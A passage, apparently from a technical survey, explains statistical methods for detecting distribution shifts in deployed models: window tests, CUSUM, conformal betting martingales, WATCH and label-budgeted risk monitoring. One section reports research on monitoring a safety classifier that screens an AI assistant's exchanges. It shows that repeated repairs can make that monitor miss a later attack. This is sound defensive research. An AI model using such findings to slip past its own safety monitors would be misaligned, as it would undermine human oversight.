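The first two terms measure how similar inputs are within each group, and the last measures similarity across the groups. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and cancel. With this kernel, any difference between P and Q makes the result positive. Averages computed from samples never cancel exactly, even when P and Q are the same, so one needs a permutation test to judge the size of the result. The software pools the reference inputs and the window, reshuffles them into two groups many times, and computes MMD² for each reshuffle. The p-value is the share of reshuffles whose MMD² is at least as large as the original value.

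Both tests reuse the reference set for every window, which takes a lot of computation when that set is large. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by summarizing the reference set in advance. They choose several confidence thresholds and calculate, for each, a bound on the share of normal inputs that should exceed it. The deployed detector then only counts how many inputs in the window exceed each threshold, and repeated violations of the bounds indicate a shift. They tested the detector on three ImageNet classifiers, with shifts ranging from simple noise to adversarial examples. It detected shifts at least as well overall as the KS and MMD tests and reduced computing time by five orders of magnitude.

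Every window test requires choosing a window size. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, point out that a small window makes the statistic noisy and a large one makes detection slow. The best size depends on the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If the adoption site tests a fresh window every minute, it runs 1,440 tests a day and should expect 72 false alarms.

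Overlapping windows reduce the false alarms caused by repeated testing but do not eliminate them. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated 100 draws from an unchanging bell curve. They tested whether the mean was 0 after the 20th draw and after each later one, for 81 tests in all. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm was 23%, compared with 98.4% for 81 independent tests.

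Ackerman and colleagues use change point models to control the rate of false alarms. At each time *t*, the method splits the history at every possible point, compares the data before and after each split with a two-sample test, and takes the largest difference. The alarm threshold varies with *t* so that the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays at a constant α. The average run length is then 1/α, so α = 0.0001 gives one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average. They applied the method to a classifier's top probability, so it works for any type of input. They acknowledge that it will probably miss a change that doesn't affect the model's performance.

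### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM avoids both the fixed window and the search through every split. Suppose observations follow a density *p* before the change and *q* after it, and that they are independent. If the change came at observation *k*, the data up to time *t* are more likely than they would be without a change by the factor

q(x_k)/p(x_k) × … × q(x_t)/p(x_t)

This factor is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is a sum of increments s_i = log(q(x_i)/p(x_i)), one per observation. Since *k* is unknown, CUSUM uses the starting point that makes the sum largest, or 0 if every sum is negative:

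W_t = max(0, max_k (s_k + … + s_t))

The software does not have to search for the best *k*. The best sum ending at *t* either extends the best sum ending at *t* − 1 or starts afresh, so

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + s_t), with W_0 = 0

The detector raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold *h*. Before the change the increments are negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change their average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

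KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

which is always positive when *q* differs from *p*. The total then climbs at that average rate, and the delay is roughly *h* divided by the divergence.

### Shiryaev-Roberts and Lorden's criterion

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points instead of taking the largest. It also has a simple recursion:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × q(x_t)/p(x_t), with R_0 = 0

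The table shows both procedures applied to eight scores. The standard deviation is 1, and the mean changes from 0 to 1 before the fifth score. With these values, s_t = x_t − 1/2.

| Score x_t | Increment s_t | CUSUM W_t | Shiryaev-Roberts R_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
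| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 60.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 100.7 |

If Shiryaev-Roberts raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold A, the average run length before a false alarm is at least A observations. When nothing has changed, the ratio q(x_t)/p(x_t) averages 1, so R_t grows by 1 per observation on average. At the time T of a false alarm, the expected value of R_T therefore equals the expected value of T. Since R_T is at least A, the expected value of T must be too. CUSUM with the threshold log A has the same guarantee, because it uses the largest of the likelihood ratios that Shiryaev-Roberts sums, and the largest can't exceed the sum. The argument requires the correct *p* but not the correct *q*, so a poor guess at *q* lengthens the detection delay, but the bound on false alarms still holds.

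Lorden's criterion, which the statistician Gary Lorden proposed in 1971, defines the best detector as the one with the shortest worst-case delay among those whose average run length is at least γ. The worst case covers every change time ν and every possible history before it:

sup_ν ess sup Eν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x_1, …, x_(ν−1)]

Here "ess sup" means the largest value over histories, ignoring those with probability zero, and the superscript plus sign replaces negative values with 0. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the total at zero just before the change. Lorden showed that for large γ no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

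log γ / KL(q‖p)

and that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under this criterion.

Other criteria can favour other detectors. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) lists three approaches besides the minimax one, which includes Lorden's criterion. In one of them, the change comes long after monitoring begins, and operators have already restarted the detector after many false alarms. This is a fair description of a monitor that runs for years, and Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay in this case.

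### A shift from 0 to 1

For bell curves with standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared change in the mean. A move from 0 to 1 gives 0.5. With an average run length of 10,000, the first-order delay is

log(10,000) / 0.5 = 9.21 / 0.5 ≈ 18 observations

A detector that looks only at the latest score needs a threshold of 3.72 to have the same false alarm rate. After the shift, each score has a 0.33% chance of exceeding 3.72, so the detector takes about 300 observations on average to raise an alarm.

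The figure of 18 is approximate. With the safe threshold of 9.21, the true average run length is near 64,000 by standard formulas, well above the target. Lowering the threshold to about 7.35 reduces the run length to 10,000 and shortens the worst-case delay to about 15.

The difference is greater for small shifts. Suppose the adoption site accepts one false alarm a day, an average run length of 100,000 requests, and the mean score moves from 0 to 0.1. A threshold on single scores takes about 64,000 requests, or 15 hours, to raise an alarm. CUSUM takes 2,300 requests, or 33 minutes, according to the first-order formula, and tuning its threshold cuts that to about 15 minutes. For a shift of 4 standard deviations, a single-score threshold reacts within about two observations, so CUSUM can be only slightly faster.

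These delays hold only if the designer guessed the size of the shift correctly. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score. If the mean rises only to 0.4, the increments still average −0.1, the total keeps returning to zero, and an alarm may take a very long time. The designer also needs to know *p*, but few anomaly scores follow a textbook distribution.

### Replacing the distributions with bets

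The likelihood ratio can also be interpreted as a bet. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on each observation, which multiplies the money by q(x)/p(x). If nothing has changed, this factor averages 1, so the game is fair and large winnings are evidence of a change. Any game that is fair when nothing has changed can be used this way, and some can be set up without knowing *p*.

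One such game uses ranks. Take *n* normal inputs with scores v_1 to v_n and a new input with score v_(n+1). The conformal p-value is

p = (number of scores above v_(n+1) + u × number of scores equal to it) / (n + 1)

The count of equal scores includes the new one, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 4 of 99 reference photographs score higher than the new one, its p-value falls between 0.04 and 0.05. When all the inputs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores. Successive p-values are also independent if each score joins the comparison set after its own p-value is computed.

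Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a simple way to bet on these p-values. The bettor chooses ε = −1 to bet on small values, ε = 1 to bet on large ones, or ε = 0 to sit out, and the money changes by the factor

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the money by 1.46 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The factor averages 1 for uniform p-values, so the game is fair. The choice of ε may depend on earlier p-values but not on the next one. The running product of the factors, M_t, is a conformal test martingale. "Martingale" means that its expected next value equals its present value.

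Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone makes the bettor rich. For a fair game that starts with 1 unit and never goes below zero,

P(M_t ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

A monitor that raises an alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than one on the average run length, which only limits how often false alarms occur. It also solves the problem of repeated tests, because the bound covers every time at once.

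However, the bettor loses money while waiting for a change. If nothing has changed and the bettor always chooses ε = −1, the money typically shrinks by about 4.5% per observation, so about 1% of it is left after 100 observations. When a change comes, the bettor must first recover that loss. Strategies that hold back part of the money reduce this problem.

An e-detector solves it by starting a new game with 1 fresh unit at every observation. At least one game then begins close to the change, with no losses to recover. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, set out the general theory. An e-detector is a non-negative process M whose expected value at any stopping time τ, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so far:

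E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

In other words, the expected total money in the games is at most the amount put into them. An alarm at 1/α then guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, by the argument above for Shiryaev-Roberts. Adding up the money in all the games gives a betting version of Shiryaev-Roberts, and taking the largest amount in any one game gives a betting version of CUSUM.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that when the size of the shift is unknown, one can run several e-detectors, each designed for a different shift, and average them. The average is itself an e-detector and keeps the guarantee.

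Betting on ranks detects a change somewhat more slowly than a CUSUM that is given both distributions. In the example where the mean moves from 0 to 1, the natural logarithm of the wealth of a bettor who always chooses ε = −1 grows by about 0.21 per observation after the change. To first order, reaching 10,000 takes about 44 observations, compared with 18 for the CUSUM.

### WATCH: adapting to harmless shifts

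A conformal test martingale reacts to any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. If many users with good cameras join the adoption site, the photographs change and the classifier's answers improve, but the martingale may still raise an alarm.

WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, estimates how the input distribution has shifted and tests whether that shift explains the new data. Suppose inputs had density *f* before the shift and have density *g* now. When WATCH computes the p-value, it weights each reference point in proportion to g(x)/f(x) instead of counting them all equally, so points that resemble the new traffic count for more. The software estimates this ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

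Two martingales run side by side. The main one tracks the size of the model's errors, so it needs correct answers for the incoming data. The other uses only the inputs and triggers the reweighting when it detects a change. Together, they suggest what caused the change.

| Input martingale | Main martingale after reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, no alarm |
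| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis in the table can be wrong. If the inputs and the correct answers for given inputs change together, both martingales rise and WATCH attributes the change to the inputs alone. The input martingale can also stay low when the inputs have changed, if its score is insensitive to that change.

Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on medical spending records, with 3,000 test points and a harmless shift after the 500th. The model's intervals were meant to contain the true spending 90% of the time, and the rate did not fall below that after the shift. The ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised none. On small images with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the lowest level of corruption, but WATCH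 did not. WATCH also raised no alarm at a medium level with 40% clean images, but it did raise one at the highest level with 30% clean images.

They then introduced harmful concept shifts and compared WATCH with methods that directly track how often the intervals miss the true value. The table gives the average detection delay over 200 runs, measured in observations. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, and in the last two, the average run length is 20,000.

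| Data | WATCH | Tracking misses | WATCH with Shiryaev-Roberts | Tracking misses, change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, its advantage was small except on the superconductor data, and the two methods were equally fast on the bike-sharing data. Ordinary conformal martingales were as fast as WATCH throughout, taking 115 observations on the medical spending data, for example, so the speed comes from betting on ranks. Reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms.

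The original proof was wrong because its conditions were too weak to make the weighted p-values independent. Prinster and colleagues found the error while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and later published a counterexample with three observations. The corrected version adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which means that once the unordered collection of past observations is known, their order gives no further information about the next one. A stream in which each value depends on the one before it generally violates this assumption. They note that the assumption always holds in the covariate-shift setting that WATCH tests, where observations are independent, so their experiments remain valid. The guarantee also requires the estimated ratio g(x)/f(x) to be correct, and they leave the effect of errors in that estimate to future work.

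### Learning what to bet on

WATCH needs a score chosen in advance, which is difficult for text and images because they can change in so many ways. A score designed for blurred photographs may miss a change in subject, and a general distance in embedding space reacts weakly to any one change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the software revise the score as data arrive. Each round has four steps:

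1. Using only past observations, the software estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell the data before that point from the data after it.
2. The classifier's output becomes the score f_t for the next observation.
3. When that observation x_t arrives, the return on the bet is its score minus the average score of *m* reference inputs z_1 to z_m: r_t = f_t(x_t) − (1/m) Σ_i f_t(z_i).
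4. The total money becomes M_t = (1 + M_(t−1))(1 + λ r_t), where λ sets the size of the bet. An alarm follows when the total reaches 1/α.

The software can change the scoring function f_t at every round because it chooses f_t before x_t arrives. If nothing has changed in the stream, x_t should on average score the same as the reference inputs, however f_t was chosen. With a finite reference set, this holds only approximately. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as *m*, the size of the reference set, grows. In simulations with *m* between 10 and 1,000, the average run length fell below its target only when *m* was 10 and the target was 10,000, the longest tested. They used *m* = 30 in their experiments.

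That result needs some caution for long run lengths. With only 30 reference inputs, their average score can be too low by chance, which gives every later bet a small built-in profit. Take a fixed score with a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of their simulations, and λ = 0.5. If the reference average is one standard error too low, the money grows by about 1.4% per observation, and a detector with a target run length of 10,000 observations raises a false alarm after roughly 350. A reference average that is too high can make runs extremely long, so the average run length over many reference sets still looks safe. Zhou and colleagues compared the full distribution of alarm times at a target of 300, where 30 inputs gave results close to those of a perfectly fair game. The adoption site's limit is one false alarm a day and it has plenty of normal photographs, so it should use thousands of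 them as reference inputs.

The detector has several versions, which represent the data differently. One trains its classifier on embeddings. Another uses a language model to describe each observation in short phrases, finds the topics that have become more or less common, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. An ensemble averages the two detectors.

The experiments used three sets of real data, but only the last contains a real shift:

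- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions was the fastest adaptive detector and only slightly slower than one that knew the true direction of the shift.
- In photographs of seabirds, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or in a second test the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was fastest and the questions came second.
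- In clinical notes from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, the vendor updated an AI scribe, a system that drafts notes from a consultation. The data were the edits that clinicians made to the drafts in the 60 days before and after the update. The ensemble and the embeddings were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts.

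All the adaptive detectors were faster than the fixed ones on the reviews and the clinical notes. On the yellow bills, a fixed detector given a description of the true shift did about as well as the embeddings. The same kind of detector was slow on the restaurant reviews, even though its description mentioned ambiance. It is apparently hard to write a sentence whose embedding points in the right direction.

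The questions also help explain an alarm. In one stream of clinical notes, the share of edits that removed redundant sections fell from 86% to 54%, which agreed with clinicians' reports that the new drafts were more concise. However, a question can describe something that accompanies the cause of a change without being the cause. The method was fairly expensive, at a median of $13.59 per stream of 250 clinical notes, so it would suit a small sample of the adoption site's traffic better than all 100,000 daily requests.

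### Independence over time

The guarantees depend on different assumptions, and nearly all of them restrict how observations may depend on one another over time.

| Detector | Guarantee when nothing has changed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One KS or MMD test | False alarm probability of about α | Independent observations, one planned test |
| CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts | Average run length of at least γ | Independent observations, known distribution before the change |
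| Conformal test martingale | Probability of ever raising a false alarm at most 1/c | Exchangeable observations |
| WATCH | Either of the two above | Correct labels, correct density ratio, bag sufficiency |
| Monitoring-by-betting | Average run length of at least 1/α as the reference set grows | Independent observations, a reference set from the same source, a fixed method of labelling concepts |

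Neighbouring observations in real streams are often correlated, for example when one user makes several uploads of the same litter. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step. The variance of a long sum of scores is then three times as large as for independent scores. For a CUSUM with a threshold of 7.35, this correlation reduces the average run length from 10,000 to on the order of a hundred.

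Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but an ordinary daily cycle still violates it. If people upload more dim photographs every evening, the order of the observations matters, and a conformal test martingale can grow every night. The alarm would correctly reject exchangeability but be useless to the engineers. Comparing each evening with earlier evenings removes much of this effect, and keeping only one photograph per user reduces the correlation between neighbouring observations. The version of monitoring-by-betting that uses a language model to answer questions is also vulnerable to silent updates by the model's provider, which may change the answers while the data stay the same.

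Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, in *STREAM-OOD*, tested detectors on strongly correlated data, 1,440 hours of video from traffic cameras at 30 New York intersections. The video contains 679 anomalous events, from lenses partly covered for about three minutes to construction work that lasted over twelve hours. Their method estimates the time since the last change and, at each step, the probability of a new one, called the hazard. A small neural network sets the hazard from the current anomaly score, its latest movement and its recent average. The table compares this method with CUSUM and with a constant hazard. Delay is in frames, and the last column gives the number of separate alerts per real event.

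| Method | Delay | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned hazard was best on all three measures and did almost as well when trained at 20 intersections and tested at the other ten. But it was trained on labelled examples of when changes began, which CUSUM does not use. The dataset is also private, so others cannot check the result. Even the best method would raise about 38 false alarms per camera per day of normal video, which is too many for a city with hundreds of cameras.

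Another approach is to remove the predictable part of the stream before looking for a change. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos train a model on normal data to predict the next observation and then monitor its errors. If the model captures the daily cycle and the correlation between neighbours, the errors that remain should be close to independent. Let e_t be the error at time *t*, limited to a fixed range so that one spike cannot dominate, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of normal errors. The detector is a CUSUM of squared deviations:

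W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + (e_t − μ)² − σ² − c)

The constant *c* sets the smallest change worth detecting. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos prove a lower limit on the average run length for independent errors and extend it to errors that depend on the past in limited ways. In simulations of a moving target that suddenly changed course, the detector caught every change, with an average delay of 20.5 steps at a target run length of 5,000. An MMD window test on the same errors averaged 20.6 steps with its best window size and 44.5 with its worst. Methods that compared nearest neighbours across a window missed between 13% and 87% of the changes.

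The detector was also tested on network traffic and chaotic systems, but not on the monitoring stream of an AI system. It relies on the prediction model doing worse on anomalous data, so it can miss a change that makes the stream easier to predict. If a broken camera keeps sending the same black frame, the prediction errors may shrink, and the one-sided total can stay at zero.

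## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones when labels are scarce

A change in the inputs does not always make a system less accurate. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict from a patient's age and symptoms whether a cough comes from an infection that needs treatment. The model is wrong for 12% of patients over 60 and for 8% of younger ones. The clinic sees equal numbers of both, so the overall error rate is 10%. Young families then move into the area, and younger patients come to make up 80% of the total. A detector that monitors the inputs would raise an alarm, even though the error rate has fallen to 8.8%.

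Accuracy can also fall when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new strain of the infection causes no fever and displaces ordinary colds, so the mix of ages and symptoms at the clinic doesn't change. The model clears everyone with a cough but no fever, who make up 40% of patients. It used to be wrong about 5% of them and is now wrong about 30%, which raises the overall error rate by ten percentage points.

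Ginart, Zhang and Zou point out in *MLDEMON* (2022) that input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US census data. A model trained in California to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% there. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

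### Testing the running error rate

If correct labels arrive for every input, a monitor can ignore the inputs and test the errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores harmless shifts. Let R_0 be the expected error rate on the reference data and R_k the rate at step *k* in production. The running risk is the average so far:

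R̄_t = (R_1 + … + R_t) / t

A shift counts as harmful if the running risk exceeds R_0 by more than a tolerance ε, which the operator chooses. The test has three steps:

1. Use labelled reference data to compute an upper bound U on R_0.
2. Use labelled production data to compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk that holds at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however the inputs change.

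With 2,000 labelled reference patients and an observed error rate of 10%, a standard bound gives a U of about 13%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, L_t must exceed 15%. Because the running risk covers the whole history, the test reacts slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 patients at 10%, the running risk takes another 10,000 patients to reach 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead treats the task as finding a change point, and its expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

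Betting is another way to test the errors. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet against the claim that the expected loss never exceeds a limit τ. If z_i is the loss at step *i*, between 0 and 1, the bettor's money is

M_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − τ)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − τ))

As with the conformal bets, if the alarm is raised when M_t reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. With τ = 10% and λ = 10/9, each error doubles the money and each correct answer reduces it by a ninth. The bet is fair at an error rate of 10%. At 20%, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per label and reaches 100 after about 104 labels. The restarts used in e-detectors also help here.

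Timans and colleagues use such bets to monitor a model's settings, such as the cutoff above which it flags an outlier. They run a separate game for every candidate cutoff and discard a cutoff when the money in its game reaches 1/δ. If no cutoff survives, no setting keeps the risk within the limit and the model needs an update. The guarantee covers each cutoff separately, so it does not protect an operator who keeps switching to whichever surviving cutoff looks best. They tested the method on outlier detection and on models that output sets of possible answers, including under natural shifts over time. The method needs the correct label after every decision, which few deployed systems can supply.

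### Predicting errors without labels

The simplest substitute for labels is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, answers it gives with 90% probability are right 90% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. However, Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that concept drift breaks calibration, so that confidence typically overestimates accuracy. At the clinic, the model would still be 95% confident about patients without fever when it was right about only 70% of them.

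Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the main model's error from the input. On separate labelled data, they choose a cutoff for the predicted error so that most inputs above it really do have high errors. In production they track the share of inputs above the cutoff, using the fact that

P(high error) ≥ P(flagged) − P(flagged but low error)

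Without labels, the last term is unknown in production, so they assume that on average it is no larger than it was in the labelled data. Suppose the second model flags 10% of the labelled inputs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 20% of production inputs, at least 18% of all production inputs should have high errors. The false-alarm guarantee depends on this assumption, which a harmless shift can violate. For example, the clinic might receive many patients with rare symptoms whom the second model flags but the main model diagnoses correctly.

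The second model does not have to be accurate. On four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but caught between 40% and 90% of the high errors. The share of its flags that were false almost always stayed below 25%. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

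Amoukou and colleagues created the artificial shifts by removing some groups from the main model's training data and reintroducing those groups in production. These shifts suited the method because the second model's data apparently still included the groups, so that model could learn where the main model was weak. A harder test used income classifiers trained on 2014 data from individual US states and applied to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for tracking the average. It detected them about 430 observations after they began, on average, and only 2% of its alarms were false. It missed about half of the harmful shifts partly because any rise in error, however small, counted as harmful.

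### Monitoring a safety classifier

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) apply error prediction to safety classifiers, models that pass or block an AI assistant's exchanges with users. They train small linear models, called probes, on the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. Each verdict has its own probe because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. A sequential test then raises an alarm when probable errors become more frequent.

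They tested the monitor on the classifier Llama-Guard-3 with ten categories of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training. After 2,000 clean exchanges, the share of content from one category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They ran this ten times for each category and compared the monitor with a KS test on the classifier's own score and with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates the error rate from the share of inputs whose confidence falls below a cutoff.

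| Monitor | Attacks detected, of 100 | Median attack share at the alarm | False alarms on 90 clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| KS test | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 |

The attack share reached 11.5% about 7,300 exchanges after the attack began, when roughly 420 attack items had arrived. The KS test was only slightly slower and raised no false alarms, so the probes offer little advantage for detection alone.

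ATC raised an alarm on every clean stream because the share of low-confidence exchanges was 6.1% in its calibration data and 7.3% in the later clean traffic. An error of about one percentage point would be acceptable in a monthly estimate of accuracy, but a sequential test adds it up over 19,000 exchanges until it triggers an alarm. The 90 streams were variants of a single stream, so they all shared this gap and are not 90 independent failures. Sandoval and Topcu also had to adapt ATC, which was not designed for sequential testing. With a stricter false-alarm setting, it raised alarms on 8 of the 90 streams.

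Retraining the probes on labels bought after an alarm kept performance within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. The median number of labels bought across all 100 cases was 600. But in 35 of the 79, the new probes caught no more of the harmful content than the old ones did, so the old ones would probably have stayed within five points too. Some of these alarms may therefore have signalled a change that had done little harm.

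Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. In one sequence of attacks, each repair added the latest attack to the reference data. After four repairs, 54% of the reference data came from attacks, and the fifth attack raised no alarm. All of these attacks were simulated, and a language model supplied the labels.

### Buying labels when the inputs look unusual

Operators can often get labels if they pay an expert. MLDemon, the method from Ginart and colleagues, uses the anomaly signal to decide how often to buy one:

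1. Compute an anomaly signal from the inputs, for example with a KS test on recent confidence values.
2. Rank the signal against all earlier ones.
3. Shorten the gap between labels when the rank is high and lengthen it when the rank is low, within a fixed minimum and maximum.

The maximum gap ensures that some labels arrive even when the inputs look normal. An older method, request-and-reverify, requests a batch of labels only when the anomaly signal crosses a threshold, so it gets none if accuracy falls while the inputs look normal. Ginart and colleagues show that the method has no useful worst-case guarantee with any anomaly detector.

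MLDemon gave a better overall trade-off between the number of labels and the error in its accuracy estimate than request-and-reverify or a fixed labelling schedule. The comparison used eight streams, including a spam-filled mailbox, Australian weather, and face recognition as people begin to wear masks. Request-and-reverify usually beat the fixed schedule but was sometimes much worse. MLDemon estimated accuracy from the last 15 labels, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points when accuracy is 90%, precise enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline. MLDemon's theoretical guarantee assumes that the data change gradually.

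### What free inputs are worth

Cao asks how much faster a monitor can detect harm if the inputs, which cost nothing to observe, decide when to buy labels. Only the labels can trigger an alarm, so a harmless shift cannot raise one by itself. Let *b* be the share of inputs the monitor may label while nothing has changed, *r* the new error rate, τ the acceptable limit, and A a number that is larger when false alarms must be rarer. Let h be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *r* and τ:

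h = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

As in Lorden's bound, it limits how fast evidence of the change can build up. For small budgets, the worst-case delays are approximately

labels alone: at least log A / h + 1/b

labels triggered by inputs: log A / h

The extra 1/b is the wait for the next label. With a budget of 1% and a label every 100 steps, a change just after one label goes unobserved for 99 steps. For a rise from 10% to 20% and A = 1,000,000, the first term is about 310 steps, and the wait adds 100 steps at a budget of 1% or 500 at 0.2%. A harmful shift in the inputs can prompt the monitor to request labels sooner.

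The proof limits the chance of a false alarm in the first *m* steps to m/A, because a guarantee on the average run length alone would allow useless monitors. Cao gives the example, with *b* = 1%, of a monitor that makes one random choice at the start. With probability 99% it raises an alarm immediately, and otherwise it requests every label and uses a threshold 100 times higher. This monitor meets its targets for both average run length and average label use.

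In experiments, the advantage of using inputs was much larger than 1/b, because practical label-only rules also accumulate evidence slowly. In a simulation where the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, the input-triggered monitor took about 1,300 steps to detect the change at every label budget. The fastest of 12 label-only rules took 4,692 steps at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest.

Cao then tested models trained on Californian census data to predict income and travel time. In one test, both the inputs and the error rate changed. In the other, only the correct answers changed, and the table shows in how many of 500 runs the change went undetected for 200,000 steps. The hybrid monitor splits its labeling budget between labels triggered by inputs and labels triggered by past errors.

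| Task and budget | Inputs change: delay of best label-only rule, relative to input-triggered | Inputs unchanged: missed by label-only rule | Missed by input-triggered | Missed by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 3.4 to 3.6 times | 0 | 153 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 12.2 to 12.9 times | 0 | 458 | 4 |
| Travel time, 1% | 4.4 to 4.6 times | 0 | 411 | 0 |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 18.4 to 19.5 times | 2 | 500 | 49 |

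The hybrid was almost exactly as fast as the input-triggered monitor when the inputs changed, so it is the safer choice unless labels are extremely scarce. However, it can far exceed its label budget, which applies only while the data look like the reference set, because a harmless shift can keep the trigger switched on. In Washington, DC, where the income model had become more accurate, the input-triggered monitor used more than 99.7% of all labels. At the adoption site, a 1% budget would be 1,000 labels a day, and a similar shift could raise that to nearly 100,000. A variant that resets itself after checking the labels used fewer of them, but it was tested only on the income data. The proofs also need independent checking, since Cao is the only author and used language models to help develop them.

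### Combining cheap labels with true ones

Another model can often provide labels cheaply but with errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small set of true labels to correct those errors. In each period, their estimate of the error rate is

η × (error rate on the unlabelled inputs, judged by cheap labels) + (error rate on the labelled inputs, judged by true labels) − η × (error rate on the labelled inputs, judged by cheap labels)

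Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients with only cheap labels and 50 with both cheap and true labels. Measured with the cheap labels, the model's error rate is 12% on the large group and 8% on the small one. Measured with the true labels, the error rate on the small group is 10%. With η = 1, the estimate is 12 + 10 − 8 = 14%. Any systematic mistake in the cheap labels affects the first and last terms equally and cancels on average.

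If the error rate is about 10%, the 50 true labels alone give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If the cheap and true labels disagree about whether the model was wrong for 4% of patients, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 points, roughly what 100 true labels alone would give. If they disagree for 20%, the combined estimate with η = 1 is less precise than the true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η using past data, and at η = 0 the estimate uses only the true labels.

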